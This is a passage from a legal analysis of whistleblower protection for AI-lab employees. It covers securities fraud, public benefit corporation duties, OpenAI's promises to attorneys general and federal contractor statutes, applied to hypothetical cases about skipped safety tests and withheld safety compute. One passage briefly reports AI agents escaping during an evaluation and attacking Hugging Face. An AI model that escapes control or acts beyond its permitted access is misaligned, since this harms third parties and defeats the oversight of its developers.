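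In case B, breaking the agreement with two rivals doesn't infringe the AI Act, so the engineer would need to find a separate infringement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. She could report the secret training run if she had reason to think the company hadn't given this notice, and because she maintains the computing cluster, she may know how much computing power the run will use. But the company could argue that the act doesn't apply if it never meant to put the model on the EU market. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

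The directive also covers breaches of EU competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. The engineer might therefore be better protected for reporting that her company made the agreement than for reporting that the company broke it.

The researcher in case C has an argument that she lacked under American law. The Code commits signatories to provide appropriate resources, including computing power, to the people responsible for managing systemic risks. If her team has that responsibility, depriving it of computing power could be evidence that the company isn't meeting its duties under Article 55. But the Code requires resources appropriate to the risks, not the share the company promised in public. The company could deliver only a small part of its pledge and still comply, especially if her team studies how to control future systems rather than the risks of the company's current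 models.

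## When does a misstated safety practice become a securities matter?

US securities law forbids false statements to investors about anything important to them, which can include safety. A developer that gives its safety team too little computing power may therefore have misled its shareholders, even if it has not broken an EU rule or deceived a customer. A company that drops a promised test has not deceived investors if it tells them so, but it may be committing fraud if it keeps telling them that it runs the test, even if no law required the test.

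Two federal statutes protect employees who report such fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covers public companies, and it protects reports made inside the company. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but only if the employee reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### What makes a statement to investors unlawful

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with the sale of any security, as well as omissions that make other statements misleading. Shares in a private company are securities too, so the rule covers what a startup tells a venture fund. A violation requires intent or recklessness. The law is stricter about share offerings. The SEC can bring some charges for negligence alone, and a company whose registration statement contains a material falsehood is liable to buyers even if it believed what it wrote.

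The test of materiality comes from *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), in which Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. When an event is uncertain, a court considers both its probability and the size of its effect. Even a small chance that an untested model contributes to a disaster could therefore be material, because a disaster might ruin the company.

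Developers' own statements support this argument. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business. Its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic can't easily claim that investors don't care about testing when its chief executive has written this.

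The company could still argue that investors don't care about one skipped test, and the fine for skipping it would hardly worry them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about eight minutes. An employee would need to point to a larger consequence, such as a delayed product or the loss of major customers.

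Companies often present their safety claims as opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued over them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company doesn't disclose how little basis it has for that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company saying it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says "we believe this model is safe to release" similarly implies that someone has checked. As under consumer law, a statement of intention is false only if the company never meant it.

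Securities law usually allows a company to stay silent. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and investors complained that it hadn't told them about a coming international rule that would sharply restrict the fuel's use in ships. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, though a half-truth does. A developer that has never mentioned its tests to investors can therefore keep quiet about skipping one. But if it tells investors that it tested a model for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, it can't leave out that it abandoned the biological tests halfway.

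Some statements are too vague for investors to rely on. Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had set up policies and procedures to comply with applicable rules. Federal regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business, and the share price fell. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the investors' suit because no reasonable investor would treat such generic statements as a guarantee of compliance. The same reasoning would apply to most statements that a company is "committed to safety".

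### Boeing and the exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has treated a false assurance about safety as a securities violation. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. A month later, Boeing issued a press release that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, and called the plane as safe as any that had ever flown. The release didn't mention that Boeing's own reviewers had identified a safety problem in the flight control software, or that Boeing was already redesigning that software. After a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the public that the company had followed its usual certification process and that there had been no gaps in it, although he knew of documents suggesting otherwise.

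In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC accused them of misleading investors about the plane's safety, not of building an unsafe plane, and it alleged only negligence. As with the FTC's privacy settlements, no court tested the theory, and the SEC used it only after 346 people had died in crashes.

The SEC has brought cases over exaggerated AI claims even though nobody was hurt. In March 2024, two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its system took drive-through orders without human help, although people handled most of them. Presto paid no fine, partly because it was in financial trouble. In April 2025, the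 SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, while contractors abroad were typing in the orders.

These cases are useful to an AI employee because a false description of how a system worked was enough for a securities case, and one of the companies, Nate, was private. But the false claims were about what investors were paying for, and a safety test is less directly tied to that.

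### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank compared

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, § 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies with registered shares or a duty to file regular reports with the SEC, their consolidated subsidiaries, and some contractors | Public and private companies |
| Recipient | A supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
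| Procedure | Complaint to OSHA within 180 days, with the option of federal court if the case drags on | Straight to federal court, with at least three years to sue |
| Remedies | Job back, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees | Job back, double back pay with interest, legal fees |
| Award for the tip | None | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |

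Protection depends most on who receives the report. Paul Somers, an executive at the real estate company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. An employee of a private developer who tells her manager first, as most compliance officers would want, has no claim under either federal act if she is fired before telling the SEC. California's section 1102.5 might still protect her, because securities fraud violates a federal statute.

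A whistleblower whose tip led to Boeing's settlement could have received an award of between $20 million and $60 million, but one who reported either investment adviser would have received nothing because the fines were too small.

Double back pay may be worth less to AI staff than it seems, because a court might not count lost equity as back pay. The median Anthropic engineer earns roughly $240,000 to $310,000 a year without equity, based on pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite. Twice that is $480,000 to $620,000, about what she would have earned with equity.

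Under either act, she needs a reasonable belief that her company violated securities law (Sarbanes-Oxley also covers mail, wire and bank fraud). Two cases show how much depends on explaining the connection to fraud:

- In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported that colleagues were falsifying trial data. The Labor Department's review board let their Sarbanes-Oxley claims proceed, and said that an employee doesn't have to prove each element of fraud, including materiality.
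- In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a fire safety manager at an engineering firm had complained that a colleague was approving designs that nobody had properly reviewed. A federal appeals court rejected his claim because he hadn't shown why one employee's lapses would matter to shareholders of so large a company.

A tester's report of a skipped evaluation is closer to *Sylvester* if the company recorded results for a test it never ran, and closer to *Nielsen* if she says only that someone skipped a step.

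Even an employee whose report qualifies may spend years in court. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, a bank, and SEC rules required him to certify that the views in it were his own. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2024. In 2025, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors to ask whether his complaint "tended to affect" the decision to fire him, rather than whether it actually had.

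### Which developers are listed

As of early December 2026, Sarbanes-Oxley covers most of the largest American developers. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

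OpenAI is the main exception, since it is still private and does not appear to have filed publicly for a listing. Companies can submit a draft to the SEC confidentially, but neither a draft nor a pending filing brings a company under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October and noted that the registration was not yet effective. If Anthropic had fired a researcher that week for an internal report, she would probably have had only state law to protect her. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him over safety concerns, lost his job in September 2025, while xAI was still private.

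An OpenAI employee might also rely on *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors. That case involved advisers to mutual funds that had no employees of their own, and lower courts have been reluctant to apply it to every supplier. Selling models to Microsoft probably doesn't bring OpenAI's employees under the ruling if the alleged fraud is on OpenAI's own investors. The ruling is more likely to protect staff of an outside testing firm who report that a listed developer is misrepresenting the results of their tests. Courts have generally refused to apply the act to people who work abroad, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London would have to rely on British law.

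### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's filing shows how little a prospectus may promise about safety. Anthropic refers to its "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is no more specific than Cigna's statements. The phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But the company says it can't assure investors that it will achieve that purpose or that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed.

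In its 93 pages of risk factors, Anthropic says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and that its safeguards may prove inadequate, as NDTV Profit reports. It also says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor who has read this can hardly complain later that the company guaranteed safety. An employee who reports that the safeguards are inadequate is telling investors something the company has already disclosed.

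Statements about what a company is doing now are easier to prove false than statements about the future. Anthropic says it has strict guardrails and trusted access programs to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If an employee at any listed developer knew that guardrails described this way weren't running when the company sold its shares, the description would be false even if the company had also warned about future risks.

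A warning can mislead if the thing it warns of has already happened. In 2018, Google found a bug that had exposed Google+ users' private data, and kept it secret. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic warns that its classifiers and monitoring systems may be circumvented or inadvertently disabled. If a company gave the same warning when its monitoring had already been off for a month, an employee who knew this would have good grounds for a report.

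Executives' remarks outside the filing also count. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a statement of intention, and only the company decides how much confidence is necessary. The prospectus also appears to qualify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Investors could read both statements, so an employee who reported that Anthropic was racing ahead along with the rest of the industry would struggle to show that the company had misled anyone.

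A listing also creates a legal risk for employees who own shares. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal. If one of them believes her company is hiding something material, selling before the public knows could be insider trading. Selling at the high price and then reporting the fraud would leave her worse off than doing only one of the two.

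### OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC

The securities laws also limit what a company can make its employees sign. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can violate the rule without silencing anyone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the contractor KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of no one the form had kept from contacting the agency. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources, which is private, paid $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards.

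OpenAI's exit agreements seemed to raise the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him his vested equity, which he put at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Vox reported the terms the following month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it wouldn't do so and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo could keep his equity and still speak, and he signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

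In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements had made no exception for reports of securities violations, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to inspect every such agreement and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed the company for answers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since.

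The complaint was strong on paper, because the alleged waiver is much like Monolith's and the rule doesn't require anyone to have lost money. But only the SEC enforces Rule 21F-17, so an employee can't collect damages under it. Kokotajlo got his equity back because of publicity. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it wouldn't stop a company from making a departing researcher promise not to tell a newspaper about a skipped test.

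### The cases, with and without a prospectus

In case A, the broken promise is in a safety framework on the developer's website. A false statement there can violate Rule 10b-5 because investors can read it, but the tester would have to explain why investors would care about this one, and *Nielsen* makes that difficult. Her explanation would be stronger if the untested model was the company's main source of new revenue, or if executives had discussed the framework with investors.

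Now suppose the developer's prospectus includes the sentence "we test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release". If the company had already released the untested model when it sold its shares, the sentence was false. An honest belief that another team had run the test wouldn't protect the company from liability to buyers if the error was material. If the company instead skipped the test three months after the sale, the sentence was true when investors relied on it, and companies generally have no duty to correct a statement that was accurate when they made it. The tester would then have to wait for the company to repeat the claim, perhaps in its next annual report.

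If the AI developer is publicly listed, Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells her manager about the misstatement. She should say that the company has told investors something untrue, and quote the statement. If the developer is private, she should write to the SEC before she tells anyone at work. The federal trade secret immunity also covers a confidential report to the SEC about suspected fraud.

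The engineer in case B has little to report if investors never heard about the agreement with the two rivals. Under *Macquarie*, hiding the training run from investors is not by itself a misleading statement. But if the prospectus says that the company has agreed with competitors to hold back large training runs, secretly starting one before the shares go on sale would make that sentence a half-truth at best. Investors would have reason to care, since large runs are expensive and the rivals might respond by abandoning the agreement. Neither federal act limits protection to employees who work in safety.

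Case C is stronger here than under consumer law, because investors care how a company spends its money. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's committed purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. A fifth of that would be about $179 billion. If a company of this size said in a prospectus that it devoted a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but actually devoted 2 percent, the difference would very likely be material. This would be so even if some investors were pleased to learn the truth, because a fact can be important to them without being bad news.

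OpenAI's actual pledge in 2023 is harder to use because it concerned future spending and was loosely worded. A researcher who reported it to the SEC would have needed grounds to believe that the company never meant to keep the pledge, or that it was telling investors it had already delivered the computing power.

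## Do a company's public benefit charter and its promises to attorneys general count as law?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI has also made safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An employee of either company would usually struggle to show that it broke the law by neglecting safety. The directors' duty leaves them so much freedom that neglect rarely violates it, and OpenAI's promises are closer to a contract than to a statute. OpenAI's employees have better arguments than Anthropic's, because a charity controls OpenAI and attorneys general supervise charities.

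### What Delaware asks of directors

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Section 365 of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board to balance three things when running the company: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The section doesn't set how much weight the board must give each.

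Directors also have wide protection for their judgment. A director meets her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give her a conflict of interest. If a board hears its safety team's objections and then votes to skip a safety test and release a model six weeks sooner, the directors have probably met their duties, even if most experts would have waited.

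Few people can sue over how directors strike this balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people stand to gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, can sue under Section 367. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

The stake that shareholders need in order to sue can be far smaller at a listed company than at a private one. At OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, 2 percent was worth about $10 billion. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when it listed, so 2 percent would be about $40 billion, but a group of employees with $2 million in shares could now meet the threshold. The right to sue wouldn't protect them from dismissal, though, and they would still have to overcome the deference that courts give to directors.

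### Is a breach of corporate law a violation of a statute?

California's section 1102.5 protects reports that a company violated a statute, and it doesn't exclude corporate statutes. Section 365 sets out what a board "shall" do, so an employee could argue that a board violates a statute when it ignores the company's public benefit, and that her report of this is protected. She could argue this even if she owns too few shares to sue the board herself.

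This argument works in an extreme case. If an employee has minutes in which the board tells managers to ignore the public benefit until after a share sale, the board hasn't balanced anything, and she can reasonably believe that it broke the law. The company might reply that "state statute" in section 1102.5 means a California statute. The wording doesn't say so, but she would be taking a risk by relying on that.

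Most employees know much less about the board. A tester knows that nobody ran the test, but section 365 concerns how directors make decisions, and the manager who skipped the test may never have asked the directors. If they did decide, the tester would have to explain why she thought their decision was unlawful rather than merely bad.

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders, at least every two years, a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the standards the board adopted and "objective factual information" about whether the company met its objectives. If the board has adopted compliance with the company's safety framework as a standard, and the statement claims full compliance, an employee can compare that claim with what happened without having to judge whether the board struck a lawful balance. But the board chooses the standards,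 so it can choose ones that a skipped test doesn't affect.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

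The attorneys general of both states could have opposed the plan, and OpenAI made promises to persuade them not to. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions. These are the main ones on safety:

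| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The attorneys general; the nonprofit; possibly other stockholders, because the rule is in the company's charter |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | The attorneys general; the nonprofit, through a contract with the company |
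| The committee's chair | The chair doesn't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings, and receives the safety information that its directors receive | The attorneys general; the nonprofit |
| Notice | The nonprofit tells California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control. Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes | The attorney general who is owed the notice |
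| Public reports | The company reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The attorneys general |

Ordinary public benefit law requires directors to weigh stockholders' interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider them in safety decisions. If a board paper recommended releasing a model because a delay would cost $2 billion in sales, it would help show at another public benefit corporation that the board had weighed those interests. At OpenAI, the same paper would be evidence that directors had considered them despite the prohibition.

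An employee who saw such a paper would have an unusually clear breach to report. But the rule binds directors, so it doesn't cover a product manager who skips a test to meet a launch date. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions it treats as safety and security issues, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors the restructuring.

The campaign found some evidence that the committee uses its powers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice. But the campaign found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, or that anyone told it about earlier escapes before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaign rates OpenAI as "potentially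 noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, though it doesn't know what the directors considered, and employees may know more.

### Is a report to an attorney general protected?

An employee can't sue under the California memorandum, because its only parties are the nonprofit and the attorney general, who must take any dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum also doesn't bar OpenAI from retaliating against people who report a breach. Its main advantage over a safety framework is that OpenAI can't rewrite it alone, since ending it requires both parties' written consent.

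An employee who reports a breach to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, meets section 1102.5's condition on recipients, but her report may not meet its condition on content. Bonta's office negotiated the memorandum with one organization, and a court would probably not call it a statute, rule or regulation. A report that says only that OpenAI broke its agreement with the state may therefore be unprotected, even though it went to the official to whom OpenAI made the promise. The federal trade secret immunity may not cover such a report for the same reason.

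She would do better to explain which law the breach violates, and the best candidate is charity law. Section 12598 of the California Government Code makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. Section 12588 lets him investigate, and section 12591 lets him go to court to secure compliance. According to the memorandum, these powers extend to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, such as OpenAI's.

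On this argument, the nonprofit is the wrongdoer. Its directors must carry out its charitable purpose, and they may breach that duty by letting the company they control disregard safety. Bonta has taken a similar position. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young ChatGPT users, he and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, warned OpenAI's board that it must ensure safe deployment. Bonta said this was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). It would be hard to call an employee who relied on that statement unreasonable.

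The employee's case still has a technical weakness, because section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations, while much of the law of charitable trusts comes from court decisions. Delaware law also governs most of the directors' duties, since the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. A judge who wanted to protect the employee could find enough statutory support, but the employee can't count on getting such a judge. Bonta's own suit over the Hugging Face attack uses consumer and nuisance law, which gives the employee a simpler violation to cite if the company also misled the public.

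Her position would be stronger if OpenAI had lied to get the deal. Bonta relied on information that OpenAI said was accurate when he agreed not to object. If she knew that some of it was false, she could report that OpenAI had deceived a state official, which is much easier to connect to a statute than a later breach. Her position would also be stronger if a court had ordered OpenAI to keep one of its promises, because disobeying a court order is unlawful even if the original promise was not legally binding.

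Covered employees don't need to name a violation under SB 53's danger test, so for them it doesn't matter whether the charter and promises count as law. SB 53 doesn't list Delaware's attorney general as a recipient, so an employee in San Francisco should send that kind of report to California's attorney general.

She might prefer to tell the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. But section 1102.5 may not cover a report to Kolter, who is a director of the nonprofit and doesn't supervise the company's staff. She could argue that the nonprofit's control over her employer gives him enough authority, but telling her manager or Bonta as well would be safer.

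### Who else can enforce a charity's mission

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether anyone besides an attorney general can hold the company to its charitable purpose. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, claimed that it had broken a charitable trust by becoming a profit-seeking business. OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to bring such a claim.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026, according to FindLaw's copy of her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state until 1964, when the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could also sue. A later court let a donor sue over a professorship it had paid for at UCLA. Gonzalez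 Rogers concluded that Musk could sue both as the donor who had created the alleged trust and as someone with a special interest in it.

An employee would find it much harder to qualify. The court in *Holt* wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, and it let trustees sue partly because they are few and are responsible for managing the charity. Working for a company that the charity controls is a weak basis for the same treatment.

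Musk lost on 18 May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late and didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. He said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't help a company show that its conduct was lawful. Outsiders with a right to sue can lose it by waiting, as Musk did, so early information from employees is useful to them. In practice, the attorneys general remain the main enforcers.

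### Anthropic's trust and xAI's change of status

California's charity law is much less useful to an employee of Anthropic. The Government Code mentions "public benefit corporations", but in California that term means a kind of nonprofit, so the code doesn't put a for-profit company like Anthropic under the attorney general's supervision. He can still enforce SB 53 and consumer law against the company.

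Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the board to that purpose. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change these arrangements without the trustees' consent.

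The trust could do more about a safety problem than most regulators, because its trustees can replace directors without proving that anyone broke a law. But it gives an employee little legal protection. By Anthropic's account, the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Employees as such can't, and the attorneys general don't have the kind of role they have at OpenAI. A trustee is neither a government official nor the employee's boss, so reporting to one carries the same risk as reporting to Kolter. The employee also can't argue, as someone reporting to Kolter could, that a supervising charity controls the company.

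A company can also give up its benefit status. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC, citing state records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. After that, an employee who complained that xAI was neglecting its public benefit could no longer cite this duty, although she might reasonably have believed for more than a year that it still existed. Whistleblower law usually protects employees who make that kind of factual mistake.

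Delaware companies can drop their public benefit status, usually with a majority vote of their stockholders. OpenAI would find this harder because its nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the company's stated mission, and must first give California 21 days' notice.

### When the charter helps in the three cases

In case A, the charter is most useful when SB 53 doesn't cover the promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

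Suppose only the older framework promised the skipped test. An OpenAI tester might then have no violation of SB 53 to report. She could still report a breach of the charter, and a possible failure by the nonprofit to carry out its purpose, if she knew that directors had approved the release to protect revenue. If she knew only that her manager had skipped the test, she would have little more than a broken promise to report. A tester at Anthropic would have to argue that the board had failed to balance the competing interests at all.

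The engineer in case B has a slightly better argument at OpenAI than elsewhere, because the Safety and Security Committee oversees model development as well as release, so a secret training run could fall within its authority. Keeping the run's safety risks from Kolter would break OpenAI's promise to share information with him only if managers had told the company's directors about those risks. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster is unlikely to know whether they did.

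OpenAI's charter of principles also includes its old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI. Under its agreement with Delaware, the company must use those principles to carry out its mission. Breaking a pact with two rivals to delay one training run wouldn't by itself breach the charter, because the pact is a different commitment. The engineer could cite the principles as evidence that the delay was a safety matter, and on safety matters directors could consider only the mission.

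Case C depends on what "safety and security" means. Dividing computing power between products and research is ordinary business judgment at most public benefit corporations, and section 365 protects it. But if the size of OpenAI's safety research budget counts as a safety issue, its directors can't refuse the researcher's team computing power because the chips would earn more elsewhere. Her argument has some force, especially if the directors discussed the pledge in those terms. OpenAI would reply that almost every spending decision affects safety, and that its directors couldn't run a business if they had to ignore money in all of them. A court would probably decide that the size of the research budget doesn't count as a safety issue.

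She would have a firmer basis for a report if her company's board had made the promised share of computing power a standard for measuring the company's public benefit. She could then compare the figures in the company's statement to stockholders with what her team received.

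## When do government contracts and the False Claims Act cover a safety commitment?

OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general don't stop the company from firing an employee who reports a breach. She may have better protection if her company sells AI to the federal government. Two federal statutes protect employees of government contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to the public, even when no law is broken. A third, the False Claims Act, penalizes companies that lie to get government money. It also protects employees who try to stop the fraud. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money recovered.

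### The contractor whistleblower statutes

Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers companies with contracts or grants from most civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers those that work for the Pentagon or NASA. Both protect subcontractors' employees too. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), an employee can report what she reasonably believes is evidence of any of these:

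- a breach of a law, rule or regulation connected with a federal contract or grant
- gross mismanagement of such a contract or grant
- abuse of authority in connection with one
- gross waste of federal money
- a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

The wording on danger doesn't mention a contract. Read literally, it protects an employee who reports a danger from her company's public chatbot, even if she has never worked on anything the government bought. A court might still require some connection to the company's government work.

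The contractor statutes could help the San Francisco tester whose company releases an untested model after the previous one gave effective help with making a biological weapon. Unlike SB 53, they don't require her to be a covered employee or the danger to be catastrophic, and the earlier test results would help her show that the danger is specific.

A broken contract term is not on the list of protected disclosures, and breaking a contract doesn't necessarily violate a law. An employee who reports a breach therefore has to connect it to something else, such as a procurement regulation or a false statement to the agency. She could also report the breach as gross mismanagement, but that normally means much more than one bad decision.

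It's also uncertain whether every AI deal with the government counts as a contract. The Pentagon described its 2025 deal with OpenAI as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that federal law distinguishes from contracts and grants. OpenAI could argue that section 4701 doesn't cover the deal. An employee could avoid the question if her company also held an ordinary contract with another agency.

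She has to choose the recipient carefully. A guide from the SBA, the federal agency that supports small businesses, lists the people and bodies who can receive a protected report under section 4712:

- an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress
- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
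- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The list doesn't include the press or rival companies. It also excludes colleagues who aren't responsible for addressing misconduct, so an employee who only warns the rest of her team may have no protection.

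If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then decides whether to order a remedy. If the agency refuses, or hasn't issued an order within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Both statutes use the contributing-factor standard. She can win reinstatement, back pay, other damages and legal fees.

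Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies or protects their contractors' employees when they report on intelligence work. This exemption matters more as developers put their models on classified networks.

### The bill to widen these statutes

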